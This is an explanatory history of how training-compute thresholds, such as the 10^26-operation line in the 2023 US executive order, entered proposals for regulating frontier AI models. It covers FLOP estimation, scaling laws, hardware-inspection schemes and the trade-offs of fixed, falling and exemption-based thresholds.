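# How training-compute thresholds entered proposals for governing frontier AI, 2021–2023

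## Training compute and the question regulators faced

A training-compute threshold is a rule that applies to an artificial intelligence (AI) model once its developer has used more than a stated number of arithmetic operations to train it. Researchers, AI companies and US officials developed the idea between 2021 and 2023 to single out the most advanced models for regulation. An executive order brought it into US policy in October 2023, with a main threshold of 10^26 operations. Others wanted to draw the line by what a model can do or how it compares with its rivals, and some wanted no such line.

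### Counting operations

A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed pattern of calculations. Before training, the parameters are more or less random and the model's output is useless. To train the model, the developer runs data through it. For a language model, the data is text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the task is to predict the next token. After each batch of text, the computer calculates the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions were, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. A training run repeats this loop a huge number of times.

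Nearly all of that work consists of adding and multiplying numbers in floating-point format, the usual way computers store numbers with a fractional part. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses "training compute" to mean the total number of operations in the whole training process.

FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or data centre, whereas FLOP measures the size of a job. Heim and Koessler use the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Two chips running for one week perform as many operations as one chip running for two weeks, so a developer cannot get under a limit on total compute by training more slowly.

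People confuse total operations with operations per second even in legal writing. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary of European rules, describes training compute as a cumulative number of operations "per second". Under that definition, no developer would cross the European threshold of 10^25, because doing so would take about 32 billion A100s running at once.

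The number 10^23 is a 1 followed by 23 zeros. Each increase of one in the exponent multiplies the number by ten, so 10^25 is a hundred times 10^23.

### Six operations per parameter per token

Software that counts operations as they happen sometimes over- or undercounts, according to *Please Report Your Compute*, an opinion article that appeared in *Communications of the ACM* soon after GPT-4. In practice people estimate. The usual rule comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

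training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition. The computer then goes back through the model to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations and so adds four.

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in May 2020, shows the rule at work. It had about 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

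6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, give 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP because they start from the slightly more exact figure of 174.6 billion parameters. They also state the total as 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the work that a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s does in a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Their calculation leaves out the "attention" step, which relates tokens to one another. They estimate that this step accounts for under 10% of the total for models like these.

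A second method starts from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they actually reached. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, puts that share at around 30–50% for large training runs in its methods guide, *Estimation*. At that rate, a thousand A100s could have trained GPT-3 in roughly three to six weeks. The European Commission (2025) offers developers both methods in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, and accepts any estimate that a developer believes is accurate to within 30%.

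There is less agreement on which compute to count. *Please Report Your Compute* recommends counting only the final training run, since failed experiments and trial runs are hard to track. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first phase on general data. They write that fine-tuning, the later adjustment on more specific data, usually adds around 1%, and 14% in the largest case they know of apart from one small robotics model. Yet they also cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise a model's abilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The Commission counts more than either paper recommends. If a developer generates 100 artificial samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts, unless the data is public. These differences matter mainly for models just below the threshold, where the definition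 can determine whether a model crosses it.

### Foundation models and scaling laws

Regulating AI only by use, with separate rules for hiring or medical diagnosis, became harder to defend once a single model could serve hundreds of uses. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) at Stanford University named such systems "foundation models", meaning models that learn from broad data and that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. GPT-3 was among their examples. They rejected the term "general-purpose model" because it hid the fact that these models are unfinished and must be adapted before use. They stressed that every product built on a foundation model inherits its defects, which matters for regulation. They also conceded that the social effects of a specific system with specific users are easier to reason about than those of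 a model that could be used anywhere.

Scaling laws are measured relations between a model's loss and the resources used to train it. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that loss falls smoothly, as a power law, as parameters, data or compute increase. The gains are steady but small. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, and on their fitted curve ten times the compute cuts it by about 11%. They advised developers to spend extra compute mostly on bigger models, so that a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues corrected that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), after training more than 400 models. They found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, and that the large models of the day had been trained on far too little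 text. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, using the same amount of compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but over four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks.

Later work has supported the correction. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, lists other teams that also found that parameters and training tokens should grow at roughly equal rates, though one of them found that better data lowers the ideal number of tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains why the ideal ratio, about 20 tokens per parameter, stays nearly constant as compute budgets grow. Developers now often exceed this ratio on purpose, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), because a small model trained for a long time is cheap to run.

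This history counts against using parameter count as a measure of a model's power. One model in the Commission's worked examples has 600 million parameters, about 1/290th as many as GPT-3, but it was trained on 36 trillion tokens and so used about 40% as much compute as GPT-3. Compute is an imperfect measure too, since Chinchilla and Gopher used the same amount in training but differed in ability.

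### The problem in early 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The model scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10%. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. The company clearly had the compute figure, because it had used it to predict GPT-4's final loss accurately from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict.

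Outsiders had to estimate GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI puts it at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 67 times GPT-3's, based on an estimate of the chips and time OpenAI used. *Please Report Your Compute* gives "up to" 3 × 10^25. The two estimates probably share inputs, because the article builds on data from Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Epoch describes its own evidence as secondhand reporting. It marks the figure "low-precision" in its list of models, and in its guide to methods it uses GPT-4 to illustrate its loosest grade, "speculative", which allows for an error of a factor of 31 in either direction. Taken literally, that range runs from about twice GPT-3's total to more than 6 × 10^26 FLOP, though the grades are coarse and the real uncertainty may well be smaller. The best public figure, about 2 ×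 10^25 FLOP, is an informed guess.

In the spring of 2023, a government that wanted rules for "powerful" models had an obvious example but no agreed way to describe it in law. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), a group that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and policy researchers, faced this problem in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They chose the word "could" deliberately, since many of the duties they proposed would apply before anyone knew what a model was able to do. Regulators would therefore need a way to identify these models in advance. The group suggested looking at models that advance the state of the art and, as an initial way to find those, at models trained with a very large amount of compute.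 They acknowledged that their definition was not precise enough for a regulation.

Their paper thus combines three tests that other people treated as rivals. Five answers were in play during the period:

1. A fixed compute threshold would cover every model whose training took more than a stated number of operations.
2. A capability definition would cover models that can do particular dangerous things, or plausibly could, such as helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon.
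3. A relative definition would cover models that match or surpass the best existing ones, so that the line moves with the field.
4. A compute ceiling would forbid anyone to train a model beyond a stated total.
5. The last answer was to have no special category, and to regulate what people do with AI whatever the size of the model behind it.

Each option would have had different requirements for GPT-4. A threshold or a ceiling required the training-compute figure, which OpenAI had withheld but could easily have supplied, even before training began. A capability definition required tests on the finished model and some agreement on what counts as dangerous. The relative definition was simple to apply in March 2023, when GPT-4 beat existing language models on most of the benchmarks OpenAI reported, but it gave developers no fixed number to plan around. Having no category required no facts about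 the model, which made it the easiest option to administer, but nobody would have examined the model until someone put it to use.

### Timeline, 2018 to October 2023

- **End of 2018:** The era of foundation models begins, on the dating of Bommasani and colleagues, as language researchers start to adapt one general model to many tasks.
- **January 2020:** Kaplan and colleagues publish their scaling laws and the rule of six operations per parameter per token.
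- **May 2020:** OpenAI researchers describe GPT-3 and publish its training compute, 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP.
- **August 2021:** The Stanford group introduces the term "foundation model".
- **March 2022:** Hoffmann and colleagues publish the Chinchilla result.
- **March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4 and keeps its training compute secret.
- **July 2023:** Anderljung and colleagues propose standards, registration and possibly licences for frontier AI.
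- **October 2023:** The US government issues Executive Order 14110, with reporting duties for developers whose models cross its compute threshold.

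## The view that governments should measure computing power first

The earliest policy writing on compute treated it as something to monitor. None of the main papers in this line of work, published between March 2018 and March 2023, specified how many operations should trigger a legal duty, though the last described mechanisms that could enforce such a threshold.

### Why compute is easy to count

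Policy reports of the 2010s usually mentioned computing power only in passing, as one of the things that had made recent AI possible. In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Hwang (2018) argued that it was a good place for governments to intervene. Compared with software and data, he wrote, hardware is more centralised, easier to monitor and "less able to evade efforts to govern it". He expected ethical principles for AI developers to become harder to enforce as more people gained access to the technology, and thought that policy aimed at hardware could partly make up for this.

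Hwang had in mind export controls, trade policy, support for a domestic chip industry, and standards for the hardware that runs finished models. None of these depends on how many operations went into a particular model. He also doubted that the advantage would last, because new techniques might let models learn from far fewer examples, and anyone worried about access to chips would have a reason to develop them. He called hardware policy "a useful addition to the toolkit". The title of *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS, goes much further.

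Two months after Hwang, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI chose a narrower measure. Their *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which later papers cite as "AI and Compute", counts the operations used to train a single model, because they thought this figure the most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are. The size of the biggest data centre was a poorer guide, since engineers could only make a limited number of chips work usefully on one model. Later thresholds also count the operations used to train a single model.

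Where they could, Amodei and Hernandez estimated each total by both of the usual methods. For AlexNet, the image-recognition model that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, the methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. For a system that designed neural networks automatically, they gave 22 and 31. Amodei and Hernandez aimed only to be accurate within a factor of two or three, which was enough for a trend this steep. Compute grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system of 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. In their original wording, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* preserves, they gave the doubling time as 3.5 months and noted that doubling every 18 months would have produced only a 12-fold rise. An addendum extended the series back to 1959 and found a doubling time of about two years before 2012.

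The sample consisted of well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time, so it could not show how much compute important work needs in general. An appendix lists results that needed very little compute. Anyone watching only for large training runs would have missed the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design on which GPT-3 is built. That paper used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about one forty-thousandth of GPT-3's total.

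OpenAI wanted work on safety and malicious use to start early. It also suggested that policymakers consider more funding for academic AI research, which was becoming expensive, but it did not propose any regulation.

### What governments were to measure

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic argued that governments should measure AI development themselves. They complained that facial recognition and faked video had caught governments off guard, although researchers had been working on the underlying technology for well over a decade. They also said that officials who wanted to know about AI convened a panel of experts, which was too slow.

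Most of the measurements Whittlestone and Clark proposed had nothing to do with compute. They wanted governments to test AI products for bias and reliability, follow progress on public benchmarks, count publications by field and country, and record cases of harm. They took audits of face recognition as their model. In 2018 an academic project called Gender Shades found that the accuracy of commercial systems varied by gender and skin type, and the US standards agency NIST then tested more than a hundred systems for similar gaps. Whittlestone and Clark wanted audits like these to run continuously. Governments would set the objectives and keep the core datasets and tools, while universities and companies could do some of the work under contract. Without an active government role, they feared, industry would be left to assess its own work.

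The paper lists compute with data, funding and research networks as one of many indicators of the inputs to progress. Only the last of its eight suggested pilot projects involves compute, and that project would also track who controls talent and data. One passage comes close to the later argument for a threshold. According to the paper, the compute used for language models is directly related to their potential for benefit and harm, so a government that knew where developers were using large amounts could tell early who was likely to build a highly capable system. This would give officials a warning, but it would not place any duty on developers or require a licence.

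Whittlestone and Clark also expected governments to do without inside information. Officials would read published papers and test commercial systems with no more access than an ordinary customer. OpenAI published the training compute for GPT-3 but not for GPT-4, so this approach would have worked only for the earlier model. *The Closing Window* (2026), a recent statement of the monitoring view, proposes much more, including mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles. Whittlestone and Clark did predict that governments left unprepared by a lack of information would be surprised by new systems and legislate in a hurry.

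### How fast compute was growing, and for how long it could

OpenAI based its original trend on 15 systems. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected 123, dating from 1952 to 2022, for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. Each system had to learn from data, have reported experimental results, advance the state of the art and be notable in some way, for instance by having more than 1,000 citations. The team relied on its own judgement for systems from 2020 onward, because these had had little time to collect citations. For each system, it counted only the compute used in the final training run.

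The team divided this history into three eras, though the second trend continues alongside the third:

| Trend | Systems | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year, from the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months (17.0–29.3) | about 1.5-fold |
| Deep learning, ordinary systems, 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months (4.3–9.0) | about 4-fold |
| Large-scale systems, September 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months (7.7–17.1) | about 2.3-fold |

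The third row matters most for regulation and is the least certain. It covers very expensive systems, mostly from large companies, whose training compute started at least a hundred times above the ordinary trend. Sevilla and colleagues first picked these systems out by eye and then chose a statistical cut-off to match. They write that they are "not confident in the distinction", and that the slower growth may be noise. Still, splitting the data helps explain why OpenAI found much faster growth. A single line from the ordinary systems of 2012 to the very large ones of 2017 will be steeper than the trend in either group.

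Anyone setting a fixed compute threshold needs to know which growth rate is right. Getting from GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP to 10^26, the main threshold of the later executive order, takes a little over eight doublings. A model would have reached that threshold in autumn 2022 at OpenAI's rate, in spring 2024 at the rate for ordinary systems, and in 2027 at the large-scale rate. Sevilla and colleagues did not make this calculation or recommend a rule, but offered their data to help with forecasting.

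Within two months of OpenAI's post, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing at that pace would soon become unaffordable. In *AI and Compute*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, Lohn and Musser (2022) extended OpenAI's trend line and priced a petaflop/s-day at about $450 on Google's chips. On these assumptions, training the largest model would cost as much as the $3.5 billion National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory, by October 2022, and more than the annual GDP of the United States by June 2026. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every four years, the second date would come only five months later.

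The supply of chips was a second limit, after money. Lohn and Musser estimated that data centres received about 35 million AI chips a year. If the trend continued, by the end of 2025 a single model would need all the chips in every data centre for three years. Even if the real supply was ten times their estimate, that point would come only a year later. The third limit was coordination between chips. Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model from 2021, was so large that each copy filled 280 chips, and passing results between chips takes time. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years and might already have done so.

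GPT-4 allows a rough check of Lohn and Musser's claim that OpenAI's old trend had broken. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 67 times as much compute as GPT-3, and it came out 34 months later, which implies a doubling every 5.6 months. The old trend would have put the largest model of March 2023 about 80 times higher than GPT-4. Epoch's estimate is loose but unlikely to be off by that much, so Lohn and Musser were probably right. Growth was still very fast, close to the rate that Sevilla and colleagues had found for ordinary systems.

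Lohn and Musser recommended policies that did not focus on compute. They reasoned that if progress was going to depend more on better algorithms, governments should train and attract researchers and encourage companies to give vetted outsiders access to their largest models. They did not suggest regulating models by size. CSET's *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI* later used a survey of more than 400 AI researchers to question whether policymakers could use compute to achieve all their goals.

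### How an inspector could check a training run

All these estimates depended on what developers chose to publish. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, asked how a government could check on a developer who was trying to hide a training run. The paper bases its approach on nuclear inspection. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs, so inspectors have to find out how their owners use them. Similarly, developers can train useful and harmful models on the same chips, changing only the code and data. A government that cannot tell them apart may block both, and Shavit saw signs of this in the US chip export controls of October 2022.

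The scheme has five steps:

1. Governments jointly keep a register of AI chips. Fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient training, so officials could count the chips as they left the factory and record each one's owner.
2. Software built into each chip saves a snapshot, at random moments, of the part of the model held in the chip's memory. The owner keeps the snapshot. The chip stores a hash, a short code computed from the snapshot that would come out differently if anyone altered it. If the timing were predictable, a developer could swap in an innocent model just beforehand.
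3. The developer keeps a "training transcript" for every run, containing the data in order, the settings, and copies of the model at intervals. It gives the inspector a hash of this transcript, so that it cannot rewrite the history later.
4. The inspector examines a random sample of chips, checks them for tampering and reads off the stored hashes.
5. For each hash, the developer must produce the matching transcript. On a separate computer that both sides trust, they re-run short stretches of the training to see whether the transcript really leads to the snapshot. The same computer then checks the transcript against the rule, so the inspector never sees the data.

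The scheme is practical for large runs because they need many chips. Suppose that each inspection has a chance q of turning up evidence. The chance that n inspections all miss is (1 − q)^n, so to catch a violation with probability p the inspector needs

n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

where q is the share of the developer's chips that took part in the illegal run, multiplied by the chance that such a chip holds a snapshot.

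Snapshots taken before a run passes the limit don't show a violation, so Shavit guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the limit. If the limit is 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP and a developer has 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the illegal second half of such a run, spread over a year, would occupy at least 4,000 chips, or 4% of the total. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of holding one from any given month. The chance q that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the violation is therefore about 0.038, and inspecting about 60 chips a year gives a 90% chance of catching the developer. If the limit were the size of GPT-3's training run, the illegal half would need only ten chips, and the inspector would have to examine about 24,000 chips a year for the same chance.

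Shavit also estimated that monitoring the whole world for training runs of 10^25 FLOP would take about 232 inspectors if there were ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Shavit used 10^25 FLOP as an example and did not propose it as a threshold.

The fifth step, checking a developer's training history, is the weakest. Researchers had already found ways to fool the existing methods, and Shavit needed one that would hold up against a developer willing to spend more on the forgery than on the original run, which the paper leaves as an open problem. Chip makers had also already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. No one could reliably tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to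 be exempt. Once a developer has finished an illegal model, others can copy it without leaving a trace.

Shavit took no position on what the rule should be. The scheme could support a duty to report large runs, a requirement for approval or an outright ban, and the rule could depend on the training data or test results as well as on compute. Shavit left the overview of policy options to a paper then in preparation, which was published the following year as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and others, 2024). The limit appears in the formulas only as H. Shavit wrote that governments should set it according to the capabilities of the resulting models, which scaling laws could not yet reliably predict.

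## The case for a fixed threshold on training compute

The inspection scheme had left open which models a law should cover. Shavit, Anderljung and 22 co-authors addressed that question in July 2023, in Appendix A of *Frontier AI Regulation*. The appendix already contains, in brief, most of the argument later made for a fixed compute threshold. The version they revised that November, just after the executive order, presents a threshold as one option among several and does not commit to any of them.

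### What a legal definition has to do

Anderljung and colleagues began with a list of criteria from earlier writing on legal definitions. A definition should cover the cases that need regulation and exclude those that don't. It should be precise enough to determine whether a given case falls under it, and checking should take little effort. People without expert knowledge should be able to apply it, at least in principle, and it should still work as technology advances.

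Proponents also argued that a developer of frontier AI should be able to find out before training whether the rules will apply to a planned model, because some of the proposed duties begin before training. The developer would experiment on small versions of the model to predict what the full one could do, and would test more often during training if the predictions were worrying. It might also have to meet security requirements before training began.

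Before training, a developer has only a plan that specifies the data, the model's design and training method, and a compute budget. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that nobody had a rigorous way to tell from such a plan whether the model would be dangerous. A definition of frontier AI that applies before training therefore has to be based on these inputs.

The 2023 appendix says little about why compute is a better choice than the other ingredients. Heim and Koessler explained why the following year. Anyone can count the tokens in a dataset, but their quality also matters, and it has no standard measure. Designs and training methods differ more in kind than in amount, and their parts interact, so a setting that suits one network may not suit another. Parameters are easy to count, but developers can change the count without changing the model's ability much. Some designs use only a fraction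 of the parameters for each token, and "pruning" removes parameters from a finished model. Training compute is a single number that reflects both parameters and data.

### The reasons for choosing compute

The simplest option in the appendix is to treat any foundation model as potentially dangerous if its training takes more than a set amount of compute, such as 10^26 operations. Anderljung and colleagues give several reasons in favor of this option.

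A count of operations is simple and objective. Some proponents of a fixed threshold worried about "regulatory creep", in which officials who kept a list of dangerous capabilities would define those capabilities more and more broadly over time. A government can also change a compute threshold, but it would be hard to do so unnoticed.

A developer can also estimate the count in advance. The exact total is not known until the run ends, but developers plan it carefully for technical and financial reasons. Suppose a company wants to train a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Six times the product is 6 × 10^25 operations, so the company knows that it will stay below 10^26 and would cross that line only with more than 33 trillion tokens. EU legislators later relied on the same point in the preamble to the AI Act, where they wrote that developers allocate compute before they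 start training and so can know whether a model will meet the threshold.

Compute also correlates with the breadth and depth of a foundation model's capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues inferred that it probably correlates with the chance that some of those capabilities are dangerous. This is plausible, since a model that can do more things is more likely to be able to do a harmful one, but they had no direct evidence for it. In their view, no broadly capable model had yet shown sufficiently dangerous capabilities, so they had no examples from which to estimate how much compute such capabilities require.

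Finally, compute is expensive, so a developer who crosses a high threshold can probably afford to comply with the rules. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, using what they call a rather optimistic chip rental price, and the cost of 10^25 at a tenth of that. A company with that budget can pay for tests and outside reviewers, whereas a university department often can't. This reason concerns fairness and the regulator's workload rather than danger. The workload depends heavily on where the threshold is set. According to Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, only two models had passed 10^23 operations by 2017, but more than 200 had done so by the summer of 2024.

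A threshold does well on the group's own criteria of precision and ease of use, but worse on covering the right models and keeping up with progress. It is also less simple than it looks because it applies only to foundation models, which the law must also define. The usual definition refers to "broad" data and a "wide range" of tasks, terms that Anderljung and colleagues thought too vague for a statute. They suggested that a regulator might list types of model, such as language models built on the transformer, or typical behaviours, such as competently answering questions on many topics. They were not fully satisfied with any of these options.

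### Using the number to exempt smaller models

Anderljung and colleagues expected any definition to cover too many models, because nobody could predict which ones would be dangerous. They therefore suggested exempting every model trained with less than, say, 10^26 operations, so that small and academic developers would know where they stood.

The same compute threshold can serve as a trigger or an exemption. A trigger applies the rules to every foundation model above the threshold, while an exemption excludes the models below it and lets a regulator decide about the rest by looking at what they can do. If a company uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that turns out to be mediocre, a trigger would cover it anyway, but an exemption would let the regulator leave it out. A university with a model of 10^23 operations would only need to compare that figure with the exemption threshold, without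 having to assess whether the model could help somebody build a weapon.

Using the threshold to exempt models also requires less evidence than using it to trigger scrutiny. A trigger is well targeted only if a large share of the models above the line deserve attention, while an exemption is justified as long as models below the line are almost never dangerous. In 2023, a line at 10^26 met the standard for an exemption fairly comfortably for general-purpose models. It was about five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, and Anderljung and colleagues did not think existing models posed severe risks to public safety.

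The argument for exempting models trained with little compute would not hold for specialised models. Anderljung and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Systems like this need far less compute than a large language model. Anderljung and colleagues left them out of their definition of frontier AI because they thought more targeted laws should deal with them. Exempting small models from frontier rules therefore makes sense only if other laws still apply to them.

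### A threshold that falls over time

The most serious weakness of a fixed threshold that Anderljung and colleagues admitted is that better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. Models just below the threshold therefore become more capable every year, and an exempt model is more likely to be dangerous. They suggested that the threshold could fall by a formula based on how well new models perform on standard benchmarks, and compared this to the many dollar amounts in US law that rise with the consumer price index. Once legislators have agreed on the formula, they need not vote on every change.

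They did not write the formula out. The simplest version would be

current threshold = original threshold ÷ improvement in algorithms

where the improvement is the factor by which newer methods reduce the compute needed for a given benchmark score. If developers can reach the score with half as many operations as before, the factor is 2, and a threshold of 10^26 drops to 5 × 10^25.

Pistillo and colleagues cite research which found that improvements in algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute about every nine months. A threshold lowered to keep pace would fall from 10^26 to 10^25 in two and a half years. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of compute a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. Together, the two trends would reduce the cost of a training run at the threshold from $70 million to about $3 million over the same two and a half years.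 A rule that at first covered a handful of rich companies would soon cover start-ups and perhaps some universities. The falling threshold would stay linked to capability, but it would no longer track developers' ability to pay, and it would steadily shrink the exemption meant to reassure small developers.

Heim and Koessler doubt that the threshold should fall this fast, or that it should necessarily fall at all. They argue that progress in algorithms sets only an upper limit on the speed. A formula tied to benchmarks keeps the threshold at a constant level of ability, but the law is meant to limit risk, and the risk from a given level of ability can change. It may fall if defenders gain more than attackers from the same models, for example in computer security, or if institutions learn to cope with attacks and failures. Officials may also find that the models just above the threshold are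 harmless, which would be a reason to raise it. Anderljung and colleagues had already mentioned that better defences in society would change which models deserved attention, but their formula does not account for this.

According to Heim and Koessler, cheaper chips don't make a model trained with a given amount of compute any more dangerous, and only increase the number of people who can afford to build one. A government might raise the threshold as chips get cheaper, to save small companies and its own inspectors some work, but it would be accepting more risk. California's legislature took another approach in Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill's main test covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. The cost condition would have kept small developers outside the rules however cheap compute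 became.

Another way to account for better algorithms is to keep the threshold fixed and adjust each model's compute figure. "Effective compute" is the amount of training compute a developer would have needed to get the same performance with older methods. In a 2023 comment to the US Treasury, which Pistillo and colleagues cite, a group of policy researchers suggested a threshold in units of "2022-level effective compute", much as economists state prices in the dollars of a given year. This is arithmetically equivalent to lowering the threshold over time, because doubling a model's figure has the same effect as halving the threshold.

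If a regulator announces next year's threshold for the whole field, developers can check their plans against it before training, but they can't calculate their model's effective compute until they have trained and tested it. Heim and Koessler recommend against using effective compute in regulation partly for this reason. Researchers have also not agreed on which measure of performance to use, and companies would have to reveal how good their algorithms are. A falling threshold needs an agreed measure too. Inflation adjustment works because a statistics office tracks the price of an agreed basket of goods, and nobody has yet agreed on a basket of benchmarks for AI.

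### Models released below the line

Anyone who downloads an openly released model can train it further. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations. If one company releases a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations and another trains it for a further 5 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, although neither company has reached the threshold by itself. Anderljung and colleagues proposed some minimal requirements for openly releasing models whose training compute is within one or two orders of magnitude of the threshold, but did not say what those requirements should be. With a threshold of 10^26, they would start at 10^25 or 10^24 operations.

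The appendix doesn't explain the choice of one or two orders of magnitude, but the arithmetic supports it. If a released model was trained with a tenth of the threshold compute, a developer starting from it would still need the other nine-tenths to reach the threshold, so using the model saves little. Starting from a model trained with a hundredth of the threshold compute would save only 1%.

The margin is smaller if people improve a released model with methods that need little compute, such as fine-tuning or better prompting. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that such techniques can improve a model by as much as a 30-fold increase in training compute would. Someone could therefore bring a released model trained with 10^25 operations up to the level of an unimproved model trained with 10^26 without using much compute. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators might set the threshold about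 an order of magnitude lower to allow for future techniques of this kind. Pistillo and colleagues support a lower threshold for open models in particular, because a developer can't withdraw a model after releasing it.

### An option, and not an agreed position

*Frontier AI Regulation* does "not have a definite recommendation", though people sometimes cite it as a joint call for a compute threshold. It finds none of the approaches in its appendix fully satisfying, but expresses optimism that a precise enough definition is possible. Pistillo and colleagues describe the paper accurately in their survey of the literature, where they list several works as examples of support for a threshold and separately cite this one as identifying thresholds as one of the options.

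The 24 authors also disagreed among themselves. According to the first page, being listed as an author does not mean endorsing every claim, and no author's employer endorses the paper. Some had only commented in detail or taken part in a workshop on a draft. According to the main text, some authors would have preferred to define frontier AI by its aim of pushing beyond existing capabilities. Sara Hooker, who then led the research group Cohere For AI, was one of the 24. In July 2024 she published a paper questioning whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warning that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied briefly that her paper raised some relevant challenges but lacked nuance about what thresholds can and should do.

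### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept much of this criticism. They call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because the two are connected only indirectly and loosely. More compute goes with lower loss, which usually goes with greater ability, which usually goes with greater risk. Loss falls smoothly, but ability on a particular task can jump or even get worse as models grow. Risk also depends on many other things, including how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. As an illustration, if each of the three links had a correlation of 0.9 and nothing else connected compute with risk, the overall correlation would be about 0.73. With 0.7 at each link, it would be about 0.34.

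They argue that a crude measure can still be the right one for a first sorting. They rated eleven possible measures, seven of which appear here:

| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Available before training | Outsiders can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High |
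| Amount and quality of data | Medium | Medium | Medium to high | Yes | Medium to high |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium |
| Estimates of risk | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium |

Heim and Koessler call this a "first-pass ranking", and the entries are their own judgements. Compute ranks first because it is the only measure that is easy to measure and verify, hard to circumvent, and available before training. Capability tests and direct estimates of risk correlate better with risk.

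They conclude that a crude measure should trigger only duties that are fairly light and easy to reverse, while a better measure can justify heavier ones. Under their scheme, a developer who plans a run above the threshold notifies the government, tests the model for dangerous capabilities, assesses the risks, and takes some basic precautions, such as guarding the model against theft. The results determine what else the developer must do. If the model turns out to be harmless, the developer can drop the precautions. The EU's AI Act similarly lets a developer whose model has crossed the threshold argue that it poses no systemic risk.

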